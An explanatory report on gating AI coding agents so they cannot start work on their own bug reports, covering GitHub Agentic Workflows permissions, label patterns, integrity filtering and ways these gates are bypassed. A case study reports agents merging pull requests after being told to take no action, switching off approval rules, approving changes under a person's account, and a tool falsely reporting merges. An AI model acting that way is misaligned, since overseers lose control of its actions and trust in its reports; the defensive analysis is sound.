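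Even a test written before any fix may be a poor guide to the right one. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes three tests for one bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. All three fail on the buggy code, but they differ in which of two fixes they accept.

To make reproduction a real gate, a project could run the reported test several times on the current code, in a clean environment, and compare the failure with the one in the issue. If they matched, the issue would become ready. Unlike Phoenix, the project would send all other issues to a person, who could still approve bugs that are hard to test. Many issues could need this review. Researchers are still working out why AI-written reproduction tests go wrong, and *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) is an attempt to classify the failures.

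The project would also be running code from a report that nobody had read, so the environment should contain no credentials.

Reproducing a failure can't establish what the software is supposed to do. Suppose an agent believes that a function should raise an error on an empty list, but the maintainers deliberately made it return zero. The agent's test would fail every time, on the real code and for the reason stated in the issue. The coding agent would then change behavior that the maintainers had chosen.

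## The case for letting agent-filed tasks run and reviewing the result

A reviewer could still catch that mistake. The pull request would show a function that used to return zero now raising an error, and a maintainer who remembers the decision could close it. People who would let agent-filed tasks run without prior approval argue that this is the best point for a human to decide, because a finished change is easier to judge than a report.

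A maintainer who has only a report must guess whether the bug is real and how much code the fix will touch. With a pull request, the maintainer can read the changed lines, try the new version and look at the test results. Reading a three-line fix may even be quicker than reading a one-page report.

An unwanted pull request is also easy to discard. The change stays on a separate branch until someone merges it, so closing the pull request leaves the main code unchanged. The project loses the money spent on the run and some of a reviewer's time.

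A gate before execution delays good fixes along with bad ones. Suppose an agent files ten reports on a Friday evening, and seven describe real bugs that a coding agent could fix within an hour. If a person has to start each task, no work happens until Monday, and the maintainer has to wait for the fixes. If the tasks can start without approval, the maintainer finds ten pull requests on Monday morning, merges seven and closes three.

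GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* argues that manual approval gates "create bottlenecks, defeating automation's purpose". This objection applies to approving anything an agent writes to a repository, including filing an issue as well as starting work on one. The same passage rejects overly broad permissions as too risky, so GitHub's alternative is to let agents act without approval within strict limits.

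*Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes how an agent could work through a task list overnight. For each task, the agent writes the change, runs the tests and saves the change only if they pass. It then starts the next task with a fresh memory, and a developer reviews the results in the morning. A person usually writes the specification behind the list, but Osmani also describes Compound Product, an open-source system in which an agent reads daily reports and decides what to build.

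The argument is weakest when the original report is false. A fix for a nonexistent bug may be tidy and pass every test, so the reviewer has to go back to the report and check whether the change is needed at all. A person approving the task before it ran would have checked that first. Even for real bugs, passing tests may be weak evidence that a fix is correct, as Phoenix's trial on open issues showed.

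### How one agent can start Copilot

GitHub Agentic Workflows offers three ways for an agent to start Copilot without a person approving the task.

| Method | What happens | Credential | Default limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create-issue` with `assignees: copilot` | The workflow files an issue with Copilot already assigned | Permission to write issues, and presumably a personal access token for the assignment | One issue |
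| `assign-to-agent` | The workflow assigns Copilot to an existing issue or pull request | A personal access token | One assignment |
| `create-agent-session` | The workflow opens a new Copilot session, which appears as an issue | A personal access token | One session, which a developer can raise to ten |

A personal access token is a credential that a user creates for a program. For the last two methods, GitHub asks for one with read and write access to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and automated jobs, which seems far more than assigning an issue needs. As with other safe outputs, the agent making the request never holds the token. GitHub is also testing a token broker for starting Copilot tasks and assigning issues, according to its GitHub configuration reference, so projects might not have to store a personal token.

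The limits apply to each run, so a workflow that runs every hour could still start 24 tasks a day at the default setting. By default, `assign-to-agent` acts on the issue that triggered the workflow, but a developer can let the agent choose any issue. Copilot can also open its pull request in a different repository from the issue. This suits companies that keep all their issues in one place, but the people who review the code may never have seen the report.

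A project can restore a gate in `assign-to-agent` by listing required labels, such as `copilot-ready`. According to GitHub, the job checks that the issue still has all of them immediately before assigning Copilot. If only people can add the label, a person again decides which tasks start. GitHub lists no such setting for the other two methods.

GitHub is stricter about Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects. Agentic Workflows can assign work items there to people on an approved list, but never to Copilot.

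### Projects that automate more of the process

Some projects also automate triage, review or merging. These projects are small examples of how people have designed such systems, and they don't show that the approach works elsewhere.

CleverAgents is a system meant to build software "with minimal human intervention". Its specification calls for 18 supervising agents, most of which start other agents and keep them running. Each bug-hunting agent scans one module in nine passes, looking for problems such as poor error handling and security flaws. Before filing an issue, an agent must check, among other things, that it has evidence from the code and that the finding is still current.

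The new issue gets the label `State/Unverified`. Another agent triages new issues every five minutes and changes the label to `State/Verified` when it accepts one. A coding agent can then claim the issue. An agent with a separate account reviews the finished change, and another agent merges it. An ordinary bug can go through this process without a person.

People mainly decide what the software should do. Major changes to the product's specification and changes to the agents' own instructions carry the label `needs feedback`, which blocks merging until a person removes it. This partly addresses the problem of the function that returns zero. If the maintainers have written down the function's intended behavior, a bug-hunting agent can check the code against it. However, agents can make minor clarifications to the specification without approval, so they can also change the standard they check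 the code against.

The CleverAgents developers have recorded several failures. An agent that looks for weaknesses in the tests created at least 48 issues, with "massive duplication". The agent that assigns coding work once sent workers to new issues while more than 30 pull requests were waiting, because it had read only part of the list. It must now assign a worker to every open pull request before it starts work on new issues, unless an issue is blocking the automated tests.

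The developers also limit how many agents look for problems. By default, up to four agents write code at once, while one looks for bugs, one tests features against the specification and one studies the tests.

HydraFlow, another automated development system, has an agent try to solve problems before a person sees them. The record of this design decision, *ADR-0050* (2026), lists flaky tests and coding-style errors among the routine failures that used to need human attention. About 25 kinds of failure trigger the label `hitl-escalation` ("hitl" stands for "human in the loop"), and every issue with that label used to go straight to a person.

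Now an agent gets up to three attempts at each issue, and later attempts start with the diagnoses from earlier ones. If the agent succeeds, it removes the label and links to a pull request, which a person reviews before it merges. If it fails, the issue gets the label `human-required`, along with an account of what the agent tried and ruled out.

Another argument for letting tasks run is that even a failed attempt can save a person some investigation. The developers considered an agent that would only investigate but rejected it because it would save too little work. The drawbacks of letting tasks run are the cost of the attempts and a delay, which the developers estimate at roughly three to ten minutes, for problems that do need a person. By default, the agent skips two categories of issue in which it might change the rules used to judge its own work.

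*@lead* (2026), a pull request to a small project owned by the developer ffaerber, makes full automation optional for each issue. Normally, a planning agent waits for a person to reply "yes" before it passes work to a coding agent. The label `fully-automatic`, which ffaerber had renamed `autopilot` before merging the change, removes that step. After the coding agent opens a pull request, a quality-assurance agent checks it and can merge it and close the issue.

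If the quality-assurance agent finds a bug or has any doubt, it stops and removes the label. A person can also remove the label at any time to stop the process. The workflow checks the label on every run, so removing it presumably prevents the next step but doesn't interrupt an agent that is already working.

Adding this label is a form of human approval if only people can do it. An agent that could add it to its own reports could skip the approval step.

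Inkitt, a fiction-publishing company, automates both starting and writing small, low-risk changes, where a mistake should be easy to spot. According to InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026), its system takes each change from intake to a draft pull request, limiting retries and saving its progress along the way. A person must then review and approve the change before it can merge.

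### What this approach depends on

Rejecting a pull request can't undo a leak that happened during the run, so this approach needs a sandbox to restrict what the agent can reach and credentials that allow little beyond the task. It also needs a working merge gate and reviewers with time to use it.

| Project | Sandbox | Narrow credentials | Merge gate | Reviewers with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
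| CleverAgents | Partial: separate copies of the code and limits on web access | No: agents receive account credentials in their prompts | Automated tests and a reviewing agent | Agents do most of the reviewing |
| HydraFlow | Partial: a separate working copy and a blocked web tool | Partial: a rule against using secrets | A person | Unclear: fewer escalations reach people, but they review the agent's fixes |
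| *@lead* | None mentioned | No: the quality-assurance agent's token can write and merge | The quality-assurance agent | No person needs to review an issue on autopilot |
| Inkitt | Yes: short-lived containers | Restricted permissions | A person | Helped by the limit to small changes |

A separate copy of the code stops agents from overwriting each other's work, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading other files on the machine or contacting outside servers. The CleverAgents specification says no autonomous agent has internet access, but it also lets the reviewing agent run any `curl` command, which can send data to a website unless the network blocks it. HydraFlow blocks its agent's web-fetching tool in advance, but an audit checks for changes to forbidden files only afterwards.

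GitHub has a more complete sandbox for the agents inside its workflows. In a presentation of Agentic Workflows, GitHub (2026) called agents "dangerous" and listed protections including containers, firewalls, read-only permissions and no access to secrets. When such an agent starts Copilot, however, Copilot codes in a separate session, so maintainers also have to check what that session can access.

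In CleverAgents, one agent reads the account tokens and passwords and passes the relevant ones to other agents in their prompts. An attacker could then use prompt injection to ask an agent to repeat a password in its prompt. GitHub avoids this risk by keeping the more powerful token in a separate job.

A merge gate can fail in ordinary ways. The CleverAgents merging agent used a tool that reported success even when the code-hosting platform had refused the merge, so the agent announced that it had merged pull requests that were still open. It now checks the state of each pull request after trying to merge it. GitHub warns that a workflow may successfully request a review in a repository whose rules don't require a person's approval. Agents can also approve pull requests, so an approval may not have come from a person.

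Having enough reviewer time is probably the hardest of the four conditions to meet. Osmani reports that the developer Ryan Carson predicts company founders will eventually run ten or more coding loops every night. Each loop could leave a branch to review in the morning. Osmani suggests stopping a loop if a change is much larger than expected or touches critical files outside the task, which would spare reviewers some of the worst cases.

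GitHub's *Welcome to Peli's Agent Factory* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 100 agent workflows, used mostly in one repository. The developers write that "no one can read all these outputs" but that another workflow can. They acknowledge that they took the idea to an extreme and that most repositories won't need dozens of workflows.

The share of pull requests that merge gives a rough idea of how much reviewing leads to something useful. Three of the workflows in that experiment produced very different results:

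| Workflow | How its tasks begin | Pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Plan Command | A developer types `/plan` | 514 of 761 (67%) |
| Discussion Task Miner | An agent scans discussions for tasks | 60 of 105 (57%) |
| Documentation Noob Tester | An agent explores the documentation for problems | 9 of 21 (43%) |

The workflow that a developer starts has the highest merge rate, as supporters of human approval before a task runs would expect. But the workflows also do different kinds of work, and GitHub says the documentation tester's rate is low because its work is exploratory and some of its ideas were too ambitious to carry out immediately. Even so, more than half of its pull requests had not merged, so a team short of reviewers might want a person to choose which of its issues agents work on.

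A project could keep this record for each kind of task and let agents start only the kinds whose changes usually get merged. The record would mislead if tired reviewers began approving everything, because the merge rate would rise while the quality of the changes fell. Someone would need to recheck a sample of merged changes periodically, which also takes reviewers' time.

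## The case for enforcing the gate through permissions

A project that restricts which tasks its agents may start cannot enforce that limit through instructions or a required label such as `approved` if the agent that files a bug report can also add the label. That agent might misread its instructions, or follow a prompt injection that tells it to approve its own report. The coding agent would then start, and the issue would carry the same label as one that a maintainer had approved.

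The fourth position is that the platform should not let the agent add the label. Then neither the agent's own conclusions nor an attacker's instructions could lead it to do so. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows with similar risks in mind. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, its developers expect agents to try to write where they shouldn't and to "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions". Labels are one such channel, since triage agents routinely add them.

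Permissions can't show which reports deserve work, so a project has to combine them with one of the other positions. If a person approves each task, permissions can keep agents from adding the trigger label. If a readiness check approves tasks, permissions can reserve the label for the program that runs the check.

### What the default token can't start

GitHub automatically gives every workflow run a default token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`. When a workflow uses it to open an issue or add a label, that event doesn't start another workflow.

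GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* demonstrates this with two workflows that differ only in their token. Both run when someone opens an issue and add the label `triage` to it. The first uses a personal access token, so adding the label starts any workflow set to run when an issue is labeled. The second uses the default token, so adding the label doesn't start any workflows.

The same rule can keep an agent from starting work on its own bug report. Suppose a bug finder files an issue under the default token and adds `~fix`, the label that starts the project's coding workflow. The label appears on the issue, but the workflow doesn't run. The workflow does run if a maintainer adds the label to another issue.

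GitHub created the rule to stop workflows from triggering one another in a loop by accident, and it wasn't meant as an approval system. It has two exceptions:

- **Direct requests.** The events `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, which people and programs use to start a workflow on request, always work, even under the default token.
- **Pull requests.** When a workflow opens, updates or reopens a pull request under the default token, GitHub prepares the resulting runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them.

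The first exception is the more serious one for bug reports. Agentic Workflows have a safe output called `dispatch-workflow`, which lets an agent start other workflows in the same repository. A bug finder with this output could start the coding workflow without changing any labels, if the coding workflow accepts direct requests. A developer can allow such requests without noticing, because GitHub's shorthand for label triggers, such as `on: issue labeled bug`, automatically adds `workflow_dispatch` as a second trigger, according to GitHub.

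The second exception depends on a person approving the run, but GitHub also lists a safe output that approves a waiting run. A project that relies on human approval should not make that output available to its agents.

The default token can't start Copilot either. *Can one agent start another?* (Houwing, 2026) considers a "dark factory", a software operation in which agents pass work to one another with almost no people involved. If a workflow in such a factory tries to start a new Copilot session with the default token, GitHub returns a 404 error. GitHub accepts only tokens that belong to a user, and the default token doesn't belong to one.

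Houwing gives three reasons for requiring a user's token. GitHub needs someone to charge for each session, and it charges the token's owner. Without the restriction, any repository with a workflow could run unlimited agents without a Copilot licence. And if an agent makes a questionable change, the record should name someone responsible. The default token can't assign issues to bots for the same reasons, so assigning issues to Copilot requires a personal access token.

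An agent can still get help without starting a new session. Houwing distinguishes a session from a sub-agent, which runs inside the same job and needs no token of its own. A bug finder could therefore ask a sub-agent to write a fix for the bug it has just found. However, the sub-agent has only the original run's permissions, so it can't open a pull request for the fix if that run can't. A project that wants approval before any coding starts should also tell its bug finder not to write fixes, although permissions don't enforce that instruction.

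Teams that want one agent's workflow to trigger another's will find the default token frustrating, but the workaround is easy. GitHub tells developers to use a personal access token or a GitHub App's token instead. A team might switch tokens to make one hand-off work and forget that every other label the workflow adds with the new token can now trigger a workflow too.

### Pollers and outside listeners

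GitHub's rule covers only new workflow runs that an event would otherwise start, so it doesn't apply to a program that finds the label another way, such as by polling.

GitHub describes how to build a poller with Agentic Workflows. The workflow runs on a schedule, as often as every five minutes, and skips the run unless a search finds an issue with a given label. Because the schedule starts the run, a label that an agent added under the default token works like any other. If a bug finder added `~fix` to its own report in such a project, the label would not start the coding agent immediately, but a scheduled run could start it five minutes later. The rule also doesn't cover OpenAI's Symphony, which is another poller.

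Outside systems can complete the same loop through GitHub's first exception. An agentic workflow can file an issue in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker. Jira can send a web request whenever a new issue appears, and GitHub's FAQ explains how to use that request to start a workflow through `repository_dispatch`. If a project set up both connections, an agent's report in Jira could start a coding workflow on GitHub within moments. The first connection uses a Jira token and the second uses a GitHub token stored in Jira, so neither uses the default token.

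If a project uses a poller or an outside listener, that program must therefore check for itself that a person with write access added the trigger label.

### How safe outputs work

The default-token rule limits what an agent's actions can set off. Safe outputs limit which actions the agent can take at all.

The agent can only request a change, and the system stores each request until the agent has finished. The system then checks whether the developer allowed this type of action and whether the agent has exceeded the permitted number of actions. It also removes secrets and unapproved links from the text. A separate AI-based scan can look for prompt injections, leaked secrets and malicious code. A job with its own narrow write permission then carries out the requests that pass these checks.

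According to GitHub, even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository under this arrangement. If a bug finder whose only safe output is `create-issue` reads a comment telling it to assign the bug to Copilot, it has no way to request the assignment. But safe outputs control the type of action much more tightly than its content, so the agent can still copy the malicious instruction into the issue it files, where another agent might read it.

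A person can also approve the requests before the final job runs. GitHub lets a project attach required reviewers to what it calls an environment, and a job that uses the environment pauses until one of them approves. GitHub says its own infrastructure enforces the pause, so the agent can't influence it.

A project could use this pause for `assign-to-agent`. The agent would propose assigning an issue to Copilot, and Copilot would start only after a reviewer agreed. The pause holds up all of a workflow's safe outputs, so it would be better to file and assign issues in separate workflows. Otherwise, bug reports would also wait for approval before reaching the tracker.

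### Which labels an agent can add or remove

A triage agent needs to add labels, so a project can't remove that ability. It can restrict which labels the agent adds with a list of blocked patterns, a list of allowed patterns, or both. GitHub checks the blocked patterns first and rejects any label that matches one, even if the label also matches an allowed pattern.

In GitHub's example, the blocked patterns are `~*` and `*[bot]`, and the allowed patterns are `bug`, `team-*` and `area/*`. An asterisk stands for any text.

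| Label the agent requests | Matches a blocked pattern? | Matches an allowed pattern? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bug` | No | Yes | Added |
| `~fix` | Yes, `~*` | No | Rejected |
| `team-ci[bot]` | Yes, `*[bot]` | Yes, `team-*` | Rejected |
| `urgent` | No | No | Rejected |

Projects often start the names of trigger labels with a tilde, and the first blocked pattern matches that prefix. It therefore covers any new trigger label that follows the convention. GitHub recommends blocked patterns for repositories with so many labels that listing every harmless one would be impractical. A short allowed list is safer where one is possible, because it also rejects a trigger label that someone forgot to start with a tilde.

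Removing labels is a separate output with its own allowed and blocked lists. If the developer enables it without an allowed list, the agent can remove any label that isn't blocked. This can be as dangerous as adding a trigger label, because some labels exist to hold work back. The CleverAgents label `needs feedback`, for example, would be useless if an agent could remove it.

An agent can also include labels when it asks to create an issue. GitHub describes the blocked patterns as part of the outputs that add and remove labels on existing issues, so a project should test whether its bug finder can file an issue that already carries `~fix`. If it can, the label won't start a workflow under the default token, but a poller could still pick up the issue.

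### Integrity filtering

Agentic Workflows can also limit what an agent reads. Integrity filtering assigns a trust level to each issue, pull request and comment. When an agent requests content from GitHub, a gateway removes anything below the workflow's minimum level before the model receives it, and records what it removed.

GitHub defines five levels, from most to least trusted:

| Level | What belongs to it |
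|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests, and commits in the main branch |
| `approved` | Content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators, and from trusted bots; pull requests that don't come from a fork (an outside copy of the repository); everything in a private repository |
| `unapproved` | Content from earlier contributors and first-time contributors to the project |
| `none` | Content from anyone else |
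| `blocked` | Content from users the project has blocked |

A developer can set any of the first four as the minimum. The last is never readable, whatever the minimum.

Labels and lists of users can change an item's level. The gateway starts with the level from the table and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the project has blocked the author, the level is `blocked`.
2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is `none`.
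3. If the author is on the project's list of trusted users, the level rises to at least `approved`.
4. If the item has an approval label, the level rises to at least `approved`.
5. Otherwise, the level stays the same.

The developer chooses which labels count as approval and which count as refusal. Suppose a newcomer's issue has both the approval label `human-reviewed` and the refusal label `needs-security-review`. The second rule applies before the fourth, so the issue drops to `none`, and a coding agent with a minimum of `approved` can't fetch it. The same would happen if the repository's owner had written the issue.

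The design comes from a security model called decentralized information flow control, in which every piece of data carries tags showing where it came from and how far to trust it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a GitHub-specific component assigns the tags, and a simpler one compares them with the minimum trust level set for the agent. GitHub Next acknowledges that the system relies on maintainers' judgement. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter still treats comments from it as approved.

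### Why agents' reports count as approved

By default, the filter does little to block agents' bug reports, because it gives unconfirmed reports from agents the same trust as reports from maintainers. An issue that a workflow files under the default token comes from the `github-actions` bot, whose content GitHub treats as `approved`. Copilot is also on GitHub's built-in list of trusted bots.

This is reasonable if the aim is to keep out strangers, because a project chooses which workflows to run. But the filter checks only who wrote the report, and ignores what the author had read. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining a repository with agents, recommends a minimum of `unapproved` for triage agents, so that they can see newcomers' issues, and `approved` or `merged` for agents that change code. If a triage agent can also file issues, it may copy a newcomer's text into a new one. The text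 was `unapproved` when the triage agent read it but becomes `approved` when that agent files it, so the coding agent can now read it.

In a private repository, everything counts as `approved` unless the project has blocked its author. GitHub also applies no filter to private repositories unless the developer sets a minimum level. In public repositories, the default minimum is `approved`.

A refusal label can solve this problem. If every issue an agent files is labeled `agent-filed`, and the coding workflow treats that as a refusal label, the issue drops to `none` no matter who wrote it. This also works in private repositories once the developer has set a minimum of `approved`.

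GitHub describes no check on who added or removed a label, and this is the weak point. Projects can also let emoji reactions raise or lower an item's level, but for those GitHub does describe a check, and a thumbs-up counts only if it comes from a trusted person. GitHub Next describes maintainers adding approval labels, but people with triage access can also add labels, and so can agents with the right safe output. Projects should therefore use the label patterns to stop agents from adding approval labels or removing refusal labels.

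A refusal label also hides an issue from the coding agent but doesn't stop the run. If someone adds `~fix` to an issue that still has `agent-filed`, the agent starts, fails to fetch the issue and wastes some money.

The text may also reach the agent through a setup step, which some workflows use to download material before the agent starts. The separate filter for these steps checks only the minimum level and ignores refusal labels, so a setup step could download the full text of an agent's report. GitHub's examples also insert the text of the triggering issue directly into the agent's instructions. GitHub describes the main filter as acting on the agent's tool calls, so a project should test whether it hides text inserted this way.

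### Limiting who can start a workflow

By default, anyone with write access to a repository can trigger its workflows. Administrators can now restrict this with GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*. An actor rule lists the users, roles or apps that may start workflows, and an event rule lists the events that may start them. GitHub checks both before a run begins.

These protections became generally available on 17 September 2026, according to *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026). Since then, projects have also been able to apply a rule to a single workflow file, so they can limit the coding workflow to a few maintainers while letting everyone else run the tests.

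An administrator sets these rules outside the workflow file, whereas anyone who can change the file can delete a similar check written into it. Organisations on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan can first run a rule in a trial mode, which reports what the rule would block without blocking it.

GitHub has used the same system to change one of its own defaults. In *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), it announced that public repositories would block the `pull_request_target` trigger unless a policy explicitly allows it. Workflows started by this trigger can access a repository's secrets, so if one ran an outsider's code, that code could steal them.

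### A complete configuration

A project can combine these features so that agents file bug reports freely but only a person can start work on one. The bug finder needs few settings:

```yaml
on: daily
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
    labels: [agent-filed]
```

The bug finder runs once a day under the default token. The only change it can make is to file an issue, and the job that creates the issue attaches `agent-filed`, so the agent can't leave the label off. The agent has no output for adding labels to existing issues, removing labels, assigning Copilot or starting workflows. A project whose bug finder also sorts issues would need to block it from adding labels that match `~*` and from removing `agent-filed`.

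The coding workflow has more settings:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [labeled]
    names: ["~fix"]
if: github.event.sender.type == 'User'
tools:
  github:
    min-integrity: approved
    refusal-labels: [agent-filed]
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
```

This workflow starts when someone adds `~fix`. The `if` line stops it if a bot account added the label. The configuration uses the long form of the label trigger because the shorthand would also let other programs start the workflow directly.

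An administrator then adds an actor rule that limits this workflow to people with write access. The rule should name the compiled version of the workflow file, whose name ends in `.lock.yml`, because GitHub runs that version rather than the file the developer edits.

Suppose the bug finder reports one night that the app's export function drops the last row of a table. The job files the issue with the label `agent-filed`, and nothing else happens. If the coding agent searches the tracker for related issues while fixing another bug that night, the filter hides this one.

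On Wednesday morning, a maintainer reads the report, exports a table and sees that the last row is missing. The maintainer removes `agent-filed` before adding `~fix`, because the coding workflow starts as soon as `~fix` appears and the agent can't fetch an issue that still has the `agent-filed` label. GitHub checks the maintainer's access, the workflow checks that the account isn't a bot, and the coding agent reads the issue and opens a pull request.

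The refusal label belongs only on workflows that change code. GitHub allows it to be set once for every workflow through the shared variable `GH_AW_GITHUB_REFUSAL_LABELS`, but this would also hide the reports from the bug finder, which might then report the same bug again, and from any triage agent that could have helped the maintainer.

The scheme also does not record which version of the text the maintainer approved. A project that needs that record would have to add the stored hash described earlier.

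### What happens if one part is missing

The parts overlap, so most single mistakes don't let an agent start work on its own report.

| Mistake | What can happen | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The bug finder uses a maintainer's personal token | Labels it adds can start workflows, and both sender checks see the maintainer | The bug finder has no output for adding `~fix`, and `agent-filed` hides the report |
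| Reports don't get `agent-filed` | A coding agent working on something else can read a report and treat it as trusted | The report can't start a run by itself |
| The bug finder can add `~fix` | A poller may pick up the issue, or a maintainer may assume a colleague approved it | The default token, the sender checks and `agent-filed` |
| The bug finder can remove `agent-filed` | The report becomes readable to coding agents | No run starts, because the default token can't trigger one |
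| The coding workflow has no sender checks | Someone with only triage access can start it, and so can another bot with a stronger token | The bug finder itself still can't |
| The maintainer forgets to remove `agent-filed` | The coding agent starts but can't fetch the issue | The filter, at the cost of one wasted run |

The first mistake is the most serious because it defeats the default-token rule and both sender checks. All three depend on which account acts, and an agent with a person's token acts as that person. If such an agent could also put `~fix` on a new issue, the refusal label would be the only remaining safeguard.

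Settings that could each look harmless in a separate review can also combine to bypass the gate. Suppose a developer lets the bug finder sort issues and forgets to restrict which labels it can add or remove. The bug finder can then add `~fix` to its own report and remove `agent-filed`. Nothing starts right away, because the bug finder still uses the default token. But if the project also has a poller that checks for `~fix` every five minutes, the poller will start a coding agent on a report that no person has read.

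### Where the protections end

GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, 2026). In November, InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) noted that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. How safe a workflow is therefore depends on its configuration.

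An agent with direct write permission can change the repository without submitting requests. If a developer gave the bug finder permission to write issues, the agent could use the command line to add `~fix` and remove `agent-filed`, and the system would never check those labels against the blocked patterns. The default-token rule would still prevent the coding workflow from starting, but a poller could take the issue.

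Custom jobs are steps that a developer writes to process the agent's output. One might take the agent's list of bugs and file them through GitHub's API under a personal token. GitHub describes both options in its FAQ as separate trust boundaries, which the list of safe outputs doesn't constrain. The job could label each new issue `~fix`, starting the coding workflow every time. The sender checks would pass because the token belongs to a person. If the developer also forgot to attach `agent-filed`, no check would remain to stop the coding agent.

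Developers have ordinary reasons to use both options. Safe outputs don't cover everything a project might want, and a custom job is often the quickest way to connect an agent to another system. Supporters of permissions must accept that whoever configures the workflows can undo the gate in a few lines, perhaps while fixing something unrelated.

A project can reduce this risk by requiring an administrator to review every change to its workflow files. The administrator should read the compiled file, because it shows the jobs GitHub will run and the permissions they will have. Changes to permissions take effect only after someone recompiles the workflow and commits the result, but edits to the agent's plain-English instructions apply from the next run without recompiling.

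A developer could also test the gate directly by telling the bug finder, in a copy of the repository, to file a harmless issue, add `~fix` to it and remove `agent-filed`. If either label change goes through or a coding agent starts, the configuration is wrong. The developer should give every poller time to check the tracker before deciding that the test passed, and should repeat the test whenever someone changes a token.

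## Whether a recorded approval shows that a person decided

Permissions can reserve a trigger label for a maintainer's account, but GitHub can't detect whether the maintainer or an agent is using that account. Approvals of finished pull requests have the same weakness. GitHub records which account approved which version of a change, and when. Projects that rely on a person's decision before work starts or before a change merges treat these records as evidence that someone considered the matter.

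An agent may have given the approval through a person's account, however, or a person may have given it without looking.

### Approvals at Bashi AI

The most detailed evidence of agents approving changes in a person's name comes from Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds assess borrowers. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied all 786 pull requests that the company merged into its product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026. By Manji's count, agents were involved in at least 657 of them.

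The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. It had to show that it tests and approves changes in a controlled way, and it chose its GitHub approvals as the evidence. It required every change to have a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's.

Manji is also Bashi AI's technical lead and works with two software engineers. During the study, Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at once. One session tracked the work and merged finished changes. Another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. No agent had its own account, and both of these sessions used Manji's GitHub login, which could also change the repository's protection settings.

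Claude Code saves a transcript of each session, including the commands the agent runs. Manji identified when an agent had used the account by matching the approval and merge commands in these transcripts to the GitHub events that followed. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. The transcripts go back only to 14 September because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. Manji also had no transcripts from the engineers' machines.

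Manji also recalculated whether each merge had followed the rule, instead of assuming that GitHub had enforced it. A merge passed if both of these conditions held before it happened:

- an account other than the author's had approved the exact version that merged, and the approval still stood
- the latest run of the required test on that version had finished and passed

An approval of an earlier version didn't count, and neither did a test that passed after the merge. The results below exclude a bot that updates third-party libraries.

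| Period | State of the rule | Merges that met both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Until 27 September | Administrators could merge without approval | 103 of 391 |
| 28 September to 2 October | In force, but agents suspended it for some merges | 41 of 59 |
| From 3 October, all branches | In force on the main and production branches | 267 of 273 |
| From 3 October, main branch only | In force | 263 of 263 |

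From 3 October, GitHub's records show that the gate worked every time on the main branch. But for 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and the transcripts show that an agent submitted every one of those approvals. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also carried markers from an engineer's agent. GitHub recorded these as reviews between two people, although one agent had built the change and another had submitted the approval.

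Manji decided on some of those 71 changes and had an agent pass on the decisions, and left others to agents with instructions to review the changes critically. Manji kept no record of which were which, and GitHub's records look the same in both cases.

The other 192 merges relied on the engineers' approvals. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, and that the engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides whether to approve. Asked whether they read every changed line, the engineer said, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." By this account, a person decided whether to approve these merges, but an agent did much of the reading.

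### What else the agents did with the account

On 19 August, Manji started an agent to do research and report back, and told it to take no action. The agent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Manji found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report. The approval rule now blocks unapproved merges into the main branch, but an agent told not to merge could still merge an approved change.

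Agents also switched the gate off. On 25 September, one agent extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another agent removed that restriction. That agent and its helpers then merged nine pull requests before restoring the restriction. Four days later, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds afterwards. During a security fix that began on 30 September, scripts suspended enforcement before individual merges and restored it immediately after each one.

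Agents made every change to the protection settings that appears in the transcripts, although changes made on GitHub's website wouldn't appear there. The later suspensions took place under a recorded emergency procedure, so the agents weren't necessarily disobeying anyone. But the login that let an agent approve a change also let it turn off the approval requirement.

With enforcement off, the team relied on its merge script to check the tests. On 1 October the script misread the test status of four merges and recorded them as passing, when three had failed the required test and the fourth hadn't started it.

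The six exceptions after 3 October came from a different gap. An agent merged seven pull requests into one another's branches in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in the chain, so the approvals on the last six applied to earlier versions. The rule didn't prevent this because it covered only the main and production branches. An engineer approved the combined change before it entered the main branch, so the agent broke no rule, but the history lists all seven merges under the technical lead's name.

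The team responded to unwanted behavior by writing standing rules for later agents to read. Of 45 such rules, only 3 were enforced by a mechanism such as a setting or a program, 7 were partly enforced, and 35 were instructions only. A project that merely tells its agents not to start work on unapproved issues relies on the same kind of instruction.

The study covers one company and one repository, and the rule was fully in force for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The only people who answered the survey were the two engineers Manji manages, and they may have held back criticism. The transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't check them. But the main finding reflects badly on the company's own audit evidence, so Manji had little reason to exaggerate it. The study shows that a gate can look perfect on GitHub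 while agents operate it, but it doesn't show how common this is.

### What carries over to labels that start work

Manji studied approvals of finished changes but did not measure who decided which work to start. One of the agents wrote briefs for other agents, so some of those decisions may also have been hard to trace.

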